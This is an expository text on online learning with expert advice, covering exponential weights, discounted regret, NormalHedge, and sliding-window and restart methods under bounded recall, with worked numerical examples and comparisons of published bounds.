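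The set of choices can be continuous here too. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, gives the example of a chef who is looking for the best temperature and baking time for a soufflé and learns only how each attempt turns out. When the loss is linear in d variables, van der Hoeven and colleagues obtain the best known regret rate, of order d√(T ln T), by drawing a point from the exponential weights distribution instead of playing its mean. An earlier method based on mirror descent samples differently, and its regret bound grows faster with d. For general convex losses, Lattimore judges that the algorithms are not yet ready for wide practical use, because the simple ones converge slowly and the better ones are hard to implement and tune.

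### Experts built from parts

Exponential weights can run on an enormous pool of experts without storing a weight for each one if the pool has a simple structure. Suppose each expert includes or leaves out each of n items, and its loss is the sum of the losses of the items it includes. There are 2ⁿ experts, but each expert's weight is a product with one factor for each included item. The learner can therefore draw an expert from the exponential weights distribution by including each item i independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(ηLᵢ)), where Lᵢ is that item's total loss. With 100 items, it stores 100 numbers instead of about 10³⁰ weights. *Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time* (2018) studies this set of experts. Similar shortcuts exist when the experts are routes through a network without cycles or strategies in games with several moves.

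Fan, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings*, ask whether Hedge has the best possible regret on every such set. They describe each expert by d zeros and ones and assume that its total loss in a round lies between −1 and 1. With N experts, Hedge has regret of order √(T log N). They prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(T log N/log d), so Hedge's regret is within a factor of order √(log d) of the best possible.

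The proof uses an easier problem contained in the original one. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma from combinatorics, any family of N such lists contains every combination of zeros and ones on some set of about log N/log d positions. An adversary can confine the losses to those positions, so that the learner faces that many separate yes-or-no choices. Regret on such a problem must grow as the square root of the product of T and the number of choices.

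Hedge does fall short by the full √(log d) when the learner must choose exactly m out of d items and m is between log d and √d. With 10,000 items, this covers m from 14 to 100, and √(log₂ d) is about 3.6. Fan and colleagues reach the optimal order with mirror descent and a penalty that adds a quadratic term to an entropy term:

sum over items of xᵢ² + (1/m) xᵢ ln xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the probability of including item i.

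Hedge is optimal up to a constant in other cases, including multitask learning, where the learner picks an expert for each of several tasks, and a large family of route problems. Because the bounds hide constants, the results don't show how much switching penalties would reduce regret on a given problem. The bandit versions can be further from optimal. Fan and colleagues cite a family of networks on which the standard extensions of Hedge are worse than the best possible by a factor of d^(1/4).

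### Losses with heavy tails

The entropy penalty also suits the heavy-tailed losses that Shibukawa and Ito study. Such losses can come from financial returns or electricity prices with occasional extreme values. As before, the average of |loss|^(1+ε) is at most θ.

If the learner knows ε and θ, follow the regularised leader with ordinary entropy has the best possible order of regret. It also benefits from easy data. When one expert is better than the rest by Δ per round on average, regret is of order

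(θ/Δ)^(1/ε) × ln K,

which does not grow with T. For θ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this is 10 ln K when ε = 1 and 100 ln K when ε = ½, so heavy tails make even an easy problem much slower.

Shibukawa and Ito also calculate that setting the learning rate from squared losses makes the 2025 algorithms' regret about K^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) times the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = ½ and a million experts, this factor is 10.

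When losses are heavy-tailed, the lower bound on regret is larger for a bandit learner, which sees only the loss of the expert it chose. The bound has K where the full-information bound has ln K, just as √(KT) replaces √(T ln K) for bounded losses.

### Boosting and zero-sum games

In boosting methods such as AdaBoost, the training examples act as the experts. In each round, a weak classifier trains on the weighted examples. An example has loss 1 if the classifier labels it correctly, so Hedge shifts weight towards the misclassified examples.

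Suppose each classifier is right on at least 60% of the current weight. Hedge's loss over T rounds is then at least 0.6T, so by the regret bound every example has a loss of at least 0.6T − √(T ln n/2), where n is the number of examples. For n = 1000, this is more than T/2 once T reaches 346. More than half of the classifiers are then right on any given example, so their majority vote makes no mistakes on the training data. AdaBoost improves on this scheme by setting the size of each update from the current classifier's error.

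In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players use exponential weights, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, because each player does almost as well as the best fixed reply to the other's average strategy. Adding the two regret bounds shows that if both played their average strategies, neither could gain more than the sum of the average regrets by switching to another strategy. With ten moves each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 1000 rounds, that sum is at most 0.068.

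### Slow convergence in potential games

In games that are not zero-sum, low regret guarantees less. If all players have low regret, the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player would have gained by playing the same action throughout. The players' current strategies can still be far from a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

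Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, study how long players take to reach a Nash equilibrium in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. The simplest case is two players who always receive the same payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2009 that exponential weights eventually converge to Nash equilibria in almost all potential games, but they did not show how quickly.

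Convergence can take a number of rounds exponential in m log m, where m is the number of actions each player has. In the proof, the payoffs rise step by step along a spiral through the payoff table, and most entries off the spiral are zero. To reach the next step, one player must switch to an action that has earned almost nothing so far. The new action earns only slightly more than the current one, so it takes many rounds to make up its past deficit. These delays accumulate because each step adds to the deficits of later actions.

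The result holds for entropy, the quadratic penalty and any other penalty that treats all actions alike. It still holds if the learning rate falls as 1/tᵃ with a below 1. Follow the leader, the limiting case without a penalty, can take even longer with many players. In one construction with n players and two actions each, it takes at least as many rounds as the factorial of a multiple of 2ⁿ.

Anagnostides and colleagues attribute the delay to how these methods give old payoffs full weight. Agile gradient descent, which discards the record of how far behind an action has fallen, reaches an approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially. Exponential weights at a constant learning rate can't avoid the delay this way, because their lazy and agile versions are the same.

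## How does discounting old losses work?

Exponential weights can be very slow to move from one expert to another. Suppose expert A is always right for 500 rounds while expert B loses 1 point a round, and then they swap for another 500 rounds. Whatever the learning rate, B's weight catches up with A's only after round 1000. With η = 0.0745, the best rate for 1000 rounds, the learner loses about 491 points in the second half.

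Ordinary regret does not reflect this failure. Both experts end with a total loss of 500 and the learner ends with about 500.5, so its regret is only about 0.5. A learner that switched from A to B after round 500 could have lost almost nothing.

A simple remedy is to multiply every past loss by a number α slightly below 1 at each new round. With α = 0.99, B's discounted loss is about 99 after round 500 and A's is 0. B's then shrinks while A's grows, and after 69 rounds B's is lower. With η = 0.24, the learner loses about 73 points over the 1000 rounds. If A had been perfect for 5000 rounds instead of 500, B would still overtake it after 69 rounds.

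### Discounted loss and regret

After each round, the learner updates the discounted loss of expert k from Lₖ to αLₖ + ℓₖ, where ℓₖ is the expert's latest loss. A loss from s rounds ago therefore has weight α^s. Discounted regret is the learner's discounted loss minus the expert's. In the example, the learner with a full history ends with a discounted regret of about 91 against B, out of a possible 100.

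The weights 1, α, α² and so on add up to 1/(1 − α), which is the effective window. For α = 0.99 it is 100 rounds. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, define it for a game of T rounds as the sum of the weights used so far, (1 − α^T)/(1 − α), which is never more than T or 1/(1 − α). (One version of Chernov and Zhdanov's paper gives the number of rounds that matter as of order log(1/α), which is upside down. For α = 0.99, log(1/α) is 0.01 and its reciprocal is about 100.)

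Discounting reduces the weight of a loss gradually as it ages. With α = 0.99, the last 100 rounds hold 63% of the total weight and the last 300 hold 95%. A loss counts half as much after 69 rounds, which is why B needed 69 rounds to overtake A. Dropping losses entirely after M rounds is a different method with its own problems.

Yang and colleagues prove that discounted regret against a fixed expert is a weighted average of the ordinary regrets over the last round, the last two rounds, the last three and so on. The average length of these stretches is the effective window. Because discounted regret is an average, a low value does not guarantee that the learner changes experts quickly. In the 69 rounds after A and B swap places, the learner loses to B in almost every round, yet its discounted regret against B stays below zero because B's earlier losses still count.

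### The weight update

Freund and Hsu (2008), in *A new Hedging algorithm and its application to inferring latent random variables*, rewrote Hedge for discounted totals, and Chernov and Zhdanov presented a more general treatment in 2010. With a constant learning rate, each round of their method runs as follows:

1. The learner raises every expert's weight to the power α.
2. It divides the weights by their sum to get the shares, and predicts.
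3. When the losses arrive, it multiplies the weight of expert k by exp(−ηℓₖ).

A weight is the exponential of −η times a discounted loss, so raising it to the power α multiplies that loss by α. This discounts all past losses at once, and the learner still stores only one number per expert. Multiplying every weight by α instead would have no effect, because the common factor cancels when the learner computes the shares.

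Raising the weights to the power α pulls them towards each other. Suppose α = 0.99 and one expert has 100 times the weight of another. If both then have the same loss in every round, the ratio falls to 95.5 after one round and to 10 after 69. Without discounting, it would stay at 100. In terms of mirror descent, the new shares minimise the latest loss plus a penalty, which is α times the distance from the old shares plus 1 − α times the distance from equal shares.

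If the experts have unequal starting weights, the learner can leave those weights out of the power and multiply them back in when it computes the shares. Discounting then pulls the shares back towards the starting weights rather than towards equal shares. As in the undiscounted case, ln(1/starting weight) replaces ln K in the bounds.

### Proof of the discounted bound

With losses between 0 and 1 and a constant rate η, the discounted regret against every expert satisfies

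discounted regret ≤ ln K/η + η/(8(1 − α))

after every round. The proof is close to the one for ordinary regret, with one extra step for the discounting.

Let Dₖ be the discounted regret against expert k, and let S be the discounted number of rounds so far, 1 + α + α² and so on. For each expert, define

vₖ = exp(ηDₖ − η²S/8).

All these numbers start at 1, and their average over the K experts never exceeds 1. We can show this by splitting a round into two parts.

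Discounting multiplies both Dₖ and S by α, so vₖ becomes vₖ^α. Because x^α is concave for α between 0 and 1, the average of the new values is at most the old average raised to the power α. So if the old average was at most 1, the new average is too.

Adding the new loss does not increase the sum of the K numbers. If the learner loses h, the round adds h − ℓₖ to Dₖ and 1 to S, which multiplies expert k's number by exp(η(h − ℓₖ) − η²/8). The learner's shares are proportional to the numbers vₖ^α, because these differ from its weights only by a common factor. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(η(h − ℓₖ)) under those shares is at most exp(η²/8), so the average multiplier is at most 1.

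Since the average is at most 1, each vₖ is at most K. Taking logarithms gives Dₖ ≤ ln K/η + ηS/8, where S is at most 1/(1 − α).

The best constant rate is η = √(8(1 − α) ln K), which gives

discounted regret ≤ √(ln K/(2(1 − α))).

This is the ordinary bound √(T ln K/2) with the effective window in place of T. For ten experts and α = 0.99, η is 0.43 and the bound is 10.7. The bound is the same after 100 rounds and after a million, so η can be set without knowing the horizon.

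The coin-tossing example used earlier for ordinary regret also gives a lower bound on discounted regret. If ten experts each lose 0 or 1 at random, their discounted losses have a standard deviation of about 3.5 when α = 0.99. The luckiest expert's loss is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so any learner's expected discounted regret is about 5.5. Dividing by the effective window of 100 rounds gives about 0.055 per round. No learner can guarantee less than this in the worst case, however long the game lasts, whereas ordinary regret per round can approach zero.

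### Discount factors that change

Chernov and Zhdanov also let α vary. In their protocol, a player called Accountant announces the discount factor before each round. The learner sets its rate to

η = 2√(ln K/S),

where S is again the discounted number of rounds, and its discounted regret is at most √(S ln K). If α is constant, this is at most

√(ln K/(1 − α)).

For ten experts and α = 0.99, the limit is 15.2. This is √2 times the bound for the best constant rate, but the guarantee is better in the first 18 rounds, when S is still small. If α is always 1, S equals T and the bound becomes √(T ln K), the same as for the simple falling rate without discounting. When the rate changes, the power in the first step of the update must be α times the ratio of the new rate to the old one, so that the current rate applies to all past losses.

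A varying α allows what Chernov and Zhdanov call mild restarts. A learner with outside information about when conditions change can use α = 1 most of the time and a much smaller α at those moments. Setting α = 0 would amount to starting a new game. Suppose S is 100 and Accountant announces α = 0.1 for one round. The experts' past losses then count a tenth as much, and S falls to 11. With ten experts, the learning rate rises from 0.30 to 0.92, so the learner reacts more strongly to new losses for a while.

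### Running totals and fixed end dates

Chernov and Zhdanov contrast their way of discounting losses with the one in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, which fixes an end date in advance and weights each loss by its age on that date. The weights can be any decreasing sequence, such as 1/(1 + age). With these weights, at the end of round 2, the loss from round 1 counts half as much as the loss from round 2. At the end of round 100, the two losses have weights 1/100 and 1/99, so they count almost equally. Because the relative weights change, the discounted loss can't be updated from a single running total. The guarantee holds only on the chosen date.

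In Chernov and Zhdanov's version, the ratio between the weights of two past losses never changes once both rounds are over. They illustrate this with a learner whose mistakes damage apples. The price of apples can rise but never falls, and the discounted loss is the number of apples the learner could buy today with all the money it has lost. With α = 0.99, the price rises by about 1% a round. Exponential discounting is the only kind that fits both descriptions.

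A learner that knows the end date can get a better guarantee by weighting each loss by how much it will count on that date. The bound is then ln K/η plus η/8 times the sum of the squared weights. With exponential discounting, the best η gives √(ln K/(2(1 − α²))), or 7.6 for ten experts and α = 0.99, compared with 10.7 for the running total. Long before the end date, the learner hardly reacts to losses, because they will count for little when that date arrives. Freund and Hsu derive a bound of this form for Hedge. Their proof treats the weights as scaled to one end date throughout, so it does not cover a learner that needs a guarantee after every round.

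With slower discounting, using weights of 1/√(1 + age), the total weight grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. For ten experts, the bound on discounted regret divided by total weight falls from about 0.048 for 1000 rounds to 0.006 for 100,000.

### Mixable losses

For a mixable loss, the constant bound survives discounting. Chernov and Zhdanov prove that a discounted version of the Aggregating Algorithm satisfies

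discounted regret ≤ ln K/η

after every round, for any sequence of discount factors. The proof is the one above without the terms η²S/8 and η²/8. Raising the numbers to the power α still cannot push their average above 1. Mixability then guarantees a prediction for which the new loss doesn't push it above 1 either, whatever the outcome.

With squared error on [0, 1] and ten experts, discounted regret therefore never exceeds 1.15, whether the effective window is ten rounds or ten thousand. No smaller constant works for every α up to 1, because α = 1 is the ordinary game without discounting. Chernov and Zhdanov leave open whether a smaller constant is possible when α is fixed below 1.

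The same method gives a discounted form of Vovk's linear regression. The learner replaces the sums in the matrix A and the vector b with discounted sums, but leaves the starting matrix undiscounted. It then has to invert A again in each round, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n inputs instead of n². In the regret bound, ln(T + 1) becomes ln(1 + 1/(1 − α)). For inputs and outcomes between −1 and 1, four coefficients and α = 0.99, the extra discounted loss is at most 18.5 plus the sum of the squared coefficients, however long the game lasts. (Chernov and Zhdanov print a bound with a logarithmic term four times as large as their integral gives.)

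*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) uses a discounted regression method of this type to compete with a predictor that changes over time. Its regret bound doesn't assume any limit on how large the data values are. With a well-chosen discount factor, the bound is of order d log T or √(dPT), whichever is larger, where d is the number of coefficients and P measures how much the changing predictor varies.

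### The price of forgetting

A discounted bound also limits ordinary regret, but only to a fixed amount per round. Let r_t be the learner's regret in round t alone against some fixed expert, and D_t its discounted regret against that expert after round t. Then

D_t = αD_(t−1) + r_t,

which can be rearranged as

r_t = (D_t − D_(t−1)) + (1 − α)D_(t−1).

Over T rounds, the differences in brackets add up to D_T, so

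ordinary regret = D_T + (1 − α)(D_1 + D_2 + … + D_(T−1)).

If discounted regret never exceeds a bound B, ordinary regret grows by at most (1 − α)B per round in the long run. With the best constant η, this is

√((1 − α) ln K/2).

For ten experts and α = 0.99, the bound is 0.107 per round. After 1000 rounds, the learner's ordinary regret is at most 118, compared with 34 for a learner that keeps the full history and knows the number of rounds in advance.

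Regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose two experts take turns losing 1, and the learner uses α = 0.99 and η = 0.24. The expert that didn't lose in the last round always has the lower discounted loss, so the learner gives more weight to the expert that is about to lose. The learner loses about 0.529 a round, while each expert averages 0.5. Its regret grows by 29 every 1000 rounds, about half of what the bound allows for two experts.

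Discounting also increases the learner's loss when one expert is steadily the best. Suppose that expert loses 0.1 less per round than each of nine others. With a full history, its lead grows forever, but with α = 0.99 its discounted lead approaches 10 points, which becomes 9.9 when discounted before the next prediction. With η = 0.43, its weight never exceeds about exp(0.43 × 9.9), or 70 times that of any other expert. The other nine experts together therefore keep at least 11% of the weight. As a result, the learner loses about 0.011 more per round than the best expert, or 114 points over 10,000 rounds. Without discounting, it would lose 5.4 points more in total at the same learning rate.

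The table compares three discount factors for ten experts, with the best constant η for each. The third column gives the number of rounds a newly perfect expert needs to overtake one that had been perfect for a long time. The last column gives the largest share of the weight that an expert better by 0.1 per round can reach.

| α | Effective window | Rounds to overtake | Bound on ordinary regret per round | Largest share |
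|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.34 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 693 | 0.034 | over 99.99% |

When the best expert has only a small advantage, it needs a much longer window to gain a large share of the weight. If its loss is only 0.01 lower per round, its share at α = 0.99 never exceeds about 15%, compared with 10% if all experts had equal weight. To reach half of the total weight, it needs an effective window of at least about 2600 rounds.

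Discounting adds less regret when the loss is mixable, but it still adds some. With squared error, ten experts and α = 0.99, ordinary regret can grow by at most 0.0115 per round in the long run, whereas without discounting it stays below a constant.

The best discount factor α depends on how often the best expert changes, which the learner rarely knows. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) and Yang and colleagues give bounds that hold for many values of α at once.

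### NormalHedge

The best learning rate for discounted exponential weights also depends on the number of experts. Freund and Hsu designed an algorithm for discounted regret, NormalHedge, that doesn't use this number. They write α for what is 1 − α here, and work with gains between −1 and 1. Translated to losses between 0 and 1, the weight of expert k is

Dₖ exp((1 − α)Dₖ²/2) if Dₖ is positive, and 0 otherwise,

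where Dₖ is the learner's discounted regret against that expert. If no regret is positive, all experts get equal weights.

Suppose the effective window is 10,000 rounds and the learner's discounted regrets against three experts are 200, 100 and −50. The experts' shares are then 0.90, 0.10 and 0. The third expert gets nothing because its discounted loss is higher than the learner's.

The formula comes from a potential, which measures how serious each regret is. The potential is exp((1 − α)Dₖ²/2) for a positive regret and 1 otherwise. Freund and Hsu chose this shape by considering experts whose results are mostly luck. The discounted regrets of such experts follow a bell curve, and the potential is roughly the inverse of the probability that luck alone would produce a regret of that size.

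The weight is proportional to the slope of the potential. With this choice, the positive and negative changes in regret during a round cancel to first order when averaged over the experts. A small second-order increase remains because the potential is curved. Discounting works against this increase, since it shrinks every positive regret by a fraction 1 − α in each round. The larger the regrets, the stronger this effect, and Freund and Hsu prove that the average potential always stays below 2.32. One expert's potential is therefore less than 2.32K, which gives

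discounted regret ≤ √(2 ln(2.32K)/(1 − α)).

The table compares this bound with those for exponential weights when the effective window is 10,000 rounds.

| Experts | Exponential weights, best constant rate | Chernov and Zhdanov's changing rate | NormalHedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 152 | 251 |
| 1000 | 186 | 263 | 394 |

Chernov and Zhdanov compare their bound with NormalHedge's in its original form, which is for gains between −1 and 1. Using that form doubles NormalHedge's bound and makes the difference look larger than it is.

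NormalHedge therefore has the weaker guarantee when the number of experts, K, is known. If the learner chooses η without regard to K, however, the bound for exponential weights gets worse by a factor of order √(ln K). NormalHedge avoids this, but its theorem holds only when the effective window exceeds 800 ln(2.32K) rounds, which is about 2500 rounds for ten experts and 6200 for a thousand.

NormalHedge doesn't respond to a change much faster than exponential weights do. In the example with A and B, if the learner uses NormalHedge's formula with α = 0.99, B has no weight until its discounted loss falls below the learner's, which again takes 69 rounds. Almost all the weight then moves to B at once, and the learner's total loss is about 70, compared with 73 for exponential weights.

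Freund and Hsu compared NormalHedge with discounted Hedge in simulations with 1000 experts and an effective window of 1000 rounds. The good experts all gained 1 together with a probability that varied between simulations from 0.6 to 0.9, and otherwise all lost 1. Each of the other experts gained or lost 1 based on a fair coin toss. The set of good experts changed every 1000 rounds. Over 50 runs, NormalHedge had lower regret than Hedge when the good experts were numerous and much better than the rest, especially before the first change. A version with a steeper potential, for which Freund and Hsu had no guarantee, did better than Hedge in every simulation.

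This comparison may favour NormalHedge. Hedge ran at half the learning rate given by Freund and Hsu's own bound, which makes it slower to find good experts. The window was also too short for their theorem to apply. In a second set of simulations, the pool had 10, 100 or 1000 experts, a tenth of them good. The difference between the two algorithms was larger in the smaller pools. Freund and Hsu suspected that Hedge's learning rate was the cause, but did not establish this.

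They also extended NormalHedge to experts that can abstain. Each expert states a confidence between 0 and 1, and the learner multiplies both the expert's share and its regret for the round by this number. An expert that abstains incurs no loss, but it cannot preserve a good record by abstaining, because discounting gradually reduces the regret in its favour to zero.

*A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, by Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, presents NormalHedge, a later version without discounting that has no parameters to set. Instead of a window, it uses a scale that it recalculates after every round to keep the average potential equal to e. The paper tests it on 126 distinct experts, each copied up to about a thousand times, over 32,768 rounds. The copies did not affect NormalHedge's regret. A version of Hedge that set its learning rate from the total number of experts did worse as the number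 of copies grew, because the copies raised the rate and made it slower to settle on stable weights for the good experts. But when only one of the 126 experts was good, the higher rate helped Hedge find it, so the copies improved its results.

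## What happens if only the last M rounds count?

With a sliding window, the learner runs exponential weights on the last M rounds, counting them equally and ignoring everything older, so it forgets more abruptly than with discounting. This works about as well as discounting on slowly changing data. But on other data, the learner falls behind the best expert by a fixed amount per round, and a longer window doesn't reduce that amount.

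### The windowed rule and bounded recall

If Wₖ is expert k's total loss over the last M rounds, the windowed rule gives that expert a share proportional to exp(−ηWₖ). After each round, the learner adds every expert's newest loss to its total and subtracts the loss from M rounds earlier. It therefore has to store the last M losses of every expert, which is 3000 numbers for ten experts and M = 300. A discounted learner stores only one discounted total per expert, which is ten numbers in this example.

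The windowed rule is an example of bounded recall, where each decision may depend only on the last M rounds. Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, trace the idea to game theorists of the late 1980s, including Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin, who wanted a model of repeated play that could lead to cooperation. The windowed rule is stationary, meaning that it applies the same function to the last M rounds every time, but other bounded-recall rules may also use the round number.

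There are several reasons to want bounded recall. When conditions drift, old data can mislead the learner. Some organisations delete all data after a fixed period, and privacy laws can require them to remove a person's data and its effect on any model trained on it. Discounting doesn't satisfy these requirements, because with α = 1 − 1/300 a loss from 300 rounds ago still counts 37% as much as a new one. Language models have a fixed context window and can't use text outside it. Economists also use learning rules to model people, who tend to give recent events more weight.

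### A sequence on which the window fails

Schneider and Vodrahalli's counterexample has two experts, A and B, and uses gains instead of losses. A gain of 1 corresponds to a loss of 0, and a gain of 0 to a loss of 1, so the weights are the same either way. For M = 300, the sequence is:

| Rounds | Who gains 1 per round | A's lead over B in the window | Windowed learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | A | rises from 0 to 300 | 300 |
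| 301–500 | B | falls from 300 to −100 | 50 |
| 501–600 | A | stays at −100 | 0 |
| 601–900 | neither | rises to 100, then falls to 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the learner puts all its weight on whichever expert leads in the window. Each round from 301 to 500 adds a gain for B and removes one of A's old gains, so A's lead falls by 2 per round. B takes the lead after 150 rounds, and the learner collects B's last 50 gains.

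The learner fails in rounds 501–600. A gains again, but each round also drops one of A's gains from rounds 201–300 out of the window. The two cancel, so A stays 100 behind B, and the learner follows B for all 100 rounds while only A gains.

The learner ends with 350 and A with 400, so the regret is 50, or M/6. (The last line of the proof gives M/18, but the two totals in it, 4M/3 and 7M/6, differ by M/6.) Nobody gains anything in rounds 601–900, so the window then contains no gains. The adversary can then repeat the sequence, adding 50 to the regret every 900 rounds, an average of 1/18 per round.

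A learner that uses the full history stays with A and earns about 400, because A's overall lead never drops below 100 after the first phase.

### Why discounting recovers

Suppose the learner instead discounts with α = 1 − 1/300, for an effective window of 300 rounds, and again follows whichever expert leads. After round 300, A's discounted lead is about 190. B overtakes A about 147 rounds later, almost the same delay as with the window. By round 500, the learner has collected about 53 of B's gains, and B's discounted lead is about 49.

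When A starts to gain again, it overtakes B after about 45 rounds, and the learner collects the remaining 55 gains. The learner's total is about 408, slightly more than A's 400. If the sequence repeats, the learner earns about 407 each time.

Discounting multiplies both experts' totals by the same factor, so it shrinks the current lead, whoever holds it, and doesn't slow an expert that is catching up. A window instead drops the oldest round at each step, which counts against whichever expert did better in that round. In rounds 501–600, A loses as much from old successes leaving the window as it gains from new ones.

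For the same reason, the proof of the discounted regret bound doesn't work for a window. That proof assigns each expert a number that grows with the learner's regret against that expert, and discounting can't push the average of these numbers above 1. Dropping an old round can push the average above 1, because it raises the number of every expert that did worse than the learner in that round.

Real exponential weights do slightly worse than these idealised learners because they take time to shift weight. With η = 0.136, the best rate for two experts and 300 rounds, the windowed learner earns about 344 and the discounted learner about 401.

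### Why another window or learning rate does not help

Changing M doesn't change the regret per round, because the adversary can scale the length of each phase with M. With M = 3000, A gains for 3000 rounds, then B for 2000, then A for 1000, followed by 3000 empty rounds. The regret is 500 over 9000 rounds, which is still 1/18, or about 0.056, per round.

A discounted learner also has some regret per round in the worst case, but the upper limit on that regret falls as the effective window grows. For two experts, the limit is 0.034 with an effective window of 300 rounds and 0.0034 with 30,000. The windowed learner's regret per round on the matching counterexample is 0.056 at both window lengths.

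Changing the learning rate doesn't help either. For M = 300, the regret on the counterexample is about 56 with η = 0.136 and about 75 with η = 0.01. As η approaches zero, the learner keeps equal weights and its regret rises to 100. As η grows, the regret approaches 50 from above.

Schneider and Vodrahalli prove the result for a broad class of rules that they call mean-based. A rule is mean-based if it gives almost no weight to any expert whose total gain is far enough behind another's. The class includes exponential weights and the usual forms of follow the perturbed leader and follow the regularised leader. Applying any of these rules to the last M rounds gives a regret of at least about 1/18 per round on some sequence. This holds even if the learner uses a different mean-based rule in every round.

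Regular alternation can be even worse. Suppose A and B take turns gaining for 200 rounds each, and M is again 300. When A's turn begins, the window holds B's last 200 gains and 100 older gains of A's. For the next 100 rounds, A's new gains only replace its old ones. Then B's gains start to leave the window, and A takes the lead 50 rounds later. The learner collects only 50 of A's 200 gains, and likewise in B's turn. Each expert averages 0.5 per round and the learner 0.25, so the regret is 0.25 per round.

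On the same data, the discounted learner with an effective window of 300 collects about 116 gains per turn, more than either expert's average. A longer window, such as 700 or 1100 rounds, can fail exactly as the 300-round window does, because the extra rounds form one or two complete 400-round cycles, and a complete cycle adds equally to both experts' totals.

### Rules that ignore order

Exponential weights depend only on each expert's total loss over the window, so shuffling the rounds in the window would not change the weights. With a full history, ignoring order does little harm in the worst case, since Hedge is close to optimal. But Schneider and Vodrahalli show that every stationary bounded-recall rule that ignores the order of the last M rounds has constant regret per round on some sequence.

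The first step of the proof uses steady data. Take a list of 300 rounds in which A gains in 120 and B in 180, and repeat it indefinitely. Any 300 consecutive rounds then contain exactly 120 gains for A and 180 for B, so once the window is full, a stationary rule that ignores order must give A the same share p in every round. This loses 0.2p per round compared with always following B. To keep regret below 0.01 per round, p can be at most about 0.05.

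The same argument applies to every mixture with a clear leader, so a rule with low regret on steady data must follow the leader in the window whenever the lead is clear. The counterexample exploits this behavior. In rounds 501–600, the window always holds 100 gains for A and 200 for B. From the counts alone, the learner can't distinguish this from steady data in which B gains two rounds out of three, where following B is right. It would need the order of the rounds to see that all the most recent gains are A's.

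A discounted sum depends on order, since newer rounds count more. It can also satisfy bounded recall if the learner drops losses more than M rounds old. With an effective window of 300 rounds and a cutoff at M = 3000, the discarded part of an expert's discounted loss is at most 0.014, so the weights hardly change. But the learner then needs a memory ten times as long as its effective window. The next two methods use the memory more efficiently.

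### Periodic restarts

The simplest fix is to run Hedge normally but reset to equal weights every M rounds. The learner then never uses data older than M rounds, but just after a reset it uses much less data than the windowed rule does.

As with the doubling trick, the total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in the blocks. Each of these is at most √(M ln K/2), so the regret per round is at most

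√(ln K/(2M)).

For two experts and M = 300 this is 0.034, the same as the long-run limit for discounting with an effective window of 300.

No rule that uses only the last M rounds can guarantee a regret of smaller order than √(ln K/M) per round. In Schneider and Vodrahalli's proof, the adversary sets the experts' gains by coin toss for M rounds, gives every expert zero gain for the next M, and then repeats the same 2M rounds. The same expert is best in every repetition, but the learner can't tell which one it is when a repetition begins, because the last M rounds were all zeros. For two experts and M = 300, the expected regret is at least 6.9 in every 600 rounds, or about 0.012 per round.

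Restarting has a disadvantage on steady data because, even if one expert is always better, the learner goes back to equal weights every M rounds and has to find that expert again. The rule is also not stationary, because it depends on how many rounds have passed since the last restart.

### Averaging over starting points

Schneider and Vodrahalli's second cure, which they call average restart, is stationary. In each round:

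1. The learner runs Hedge on the last round only, on the last two rounds, on the last three, and so on up to the last M.
2. It averages the M sets of shares and uses the result as its weights.

This amounts to averaging over M learners that each restart every M rounds, but at different times. At any moment, one has just restarted, another restarted one round ago, and so on. Since each has low regret, their average does too. The regret bound is the same as for periodic restarts, apart from small corrections at the beginning and end of the game.

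Average restart gives more influence to recent rounds because all M runs use the latest round, but only one uses the round from M rounds ago. A round's influence therefore fades steadily to zero, whereas under discounting it fades exponentially and never reaches zero.

The table compares the methods on the counterexample, again assuming that each learner, or each run within it, follows the leader in the data it uses.

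| Learner | Rounds 1–300 | Rounds 301–500 | Rounds 501–600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 300 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Window of 300 | 300 | 50 | 0 | 350 |
| Discounted, α = 1 − 1/300 | 300 | 53 | 55 | 408 |
| Restart after rounds 300 and 600 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| Average restart, M = 300 | 300 | 125 | 33 | 458 |

Periodic restarts earn 500 partly by luck, because one restart comes just as B begins to gain. With restarts after rounds 150, 450 and 750, the learner would earn 400. Average restart earns 458, the average over all possible restart times.

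Average restart needs more computation than the other methods, since with M = 300 the learner works out 300 sets of shares every round. The learner can avoid most of this work, with the same expected gain, by picking one of the M starting points at random each round and using only that run. Over 10,000 rounds, unlucky draws reduce its total gain by no more than about 215 points, with 99% probability.

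Setting M to the length of the whole game turns average restart into a new algorithm for the ordinary problem, with a regret bound of the same order as Hedge's. Unlike Hedge, it isn't mean-based. Schneider and Vodrahalli suggest it may be useful in other settings where mean-based rules fail, such as repeated sales to a buyer who uses a learning rule.

### Simulations

Schneider and Vodrahalli also compared five methods in simulations of 1000 rounds, averaging the results over ten runs. The methods were ordinary exponential weights, the windowed rule, periodic restarts, average restart, and the full-history version of average restart, all with η = ½.

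In the first simulation, one expert's average gain rose and fell in a cycle of 50, 100, 200 or 500 rounds, and M was 150. All three methods with bounded recall, including the plain window, did better than the two that used the full history. On these data, whether a method forgot old rounds mattered more than how it forgot them. But the published plot averages over the four cycle lengths. With a cycle of 200 rounds, a 150-round window tends to favour the wrong expert for the same reason as in the alternation example, so its result there may be worse than the average.

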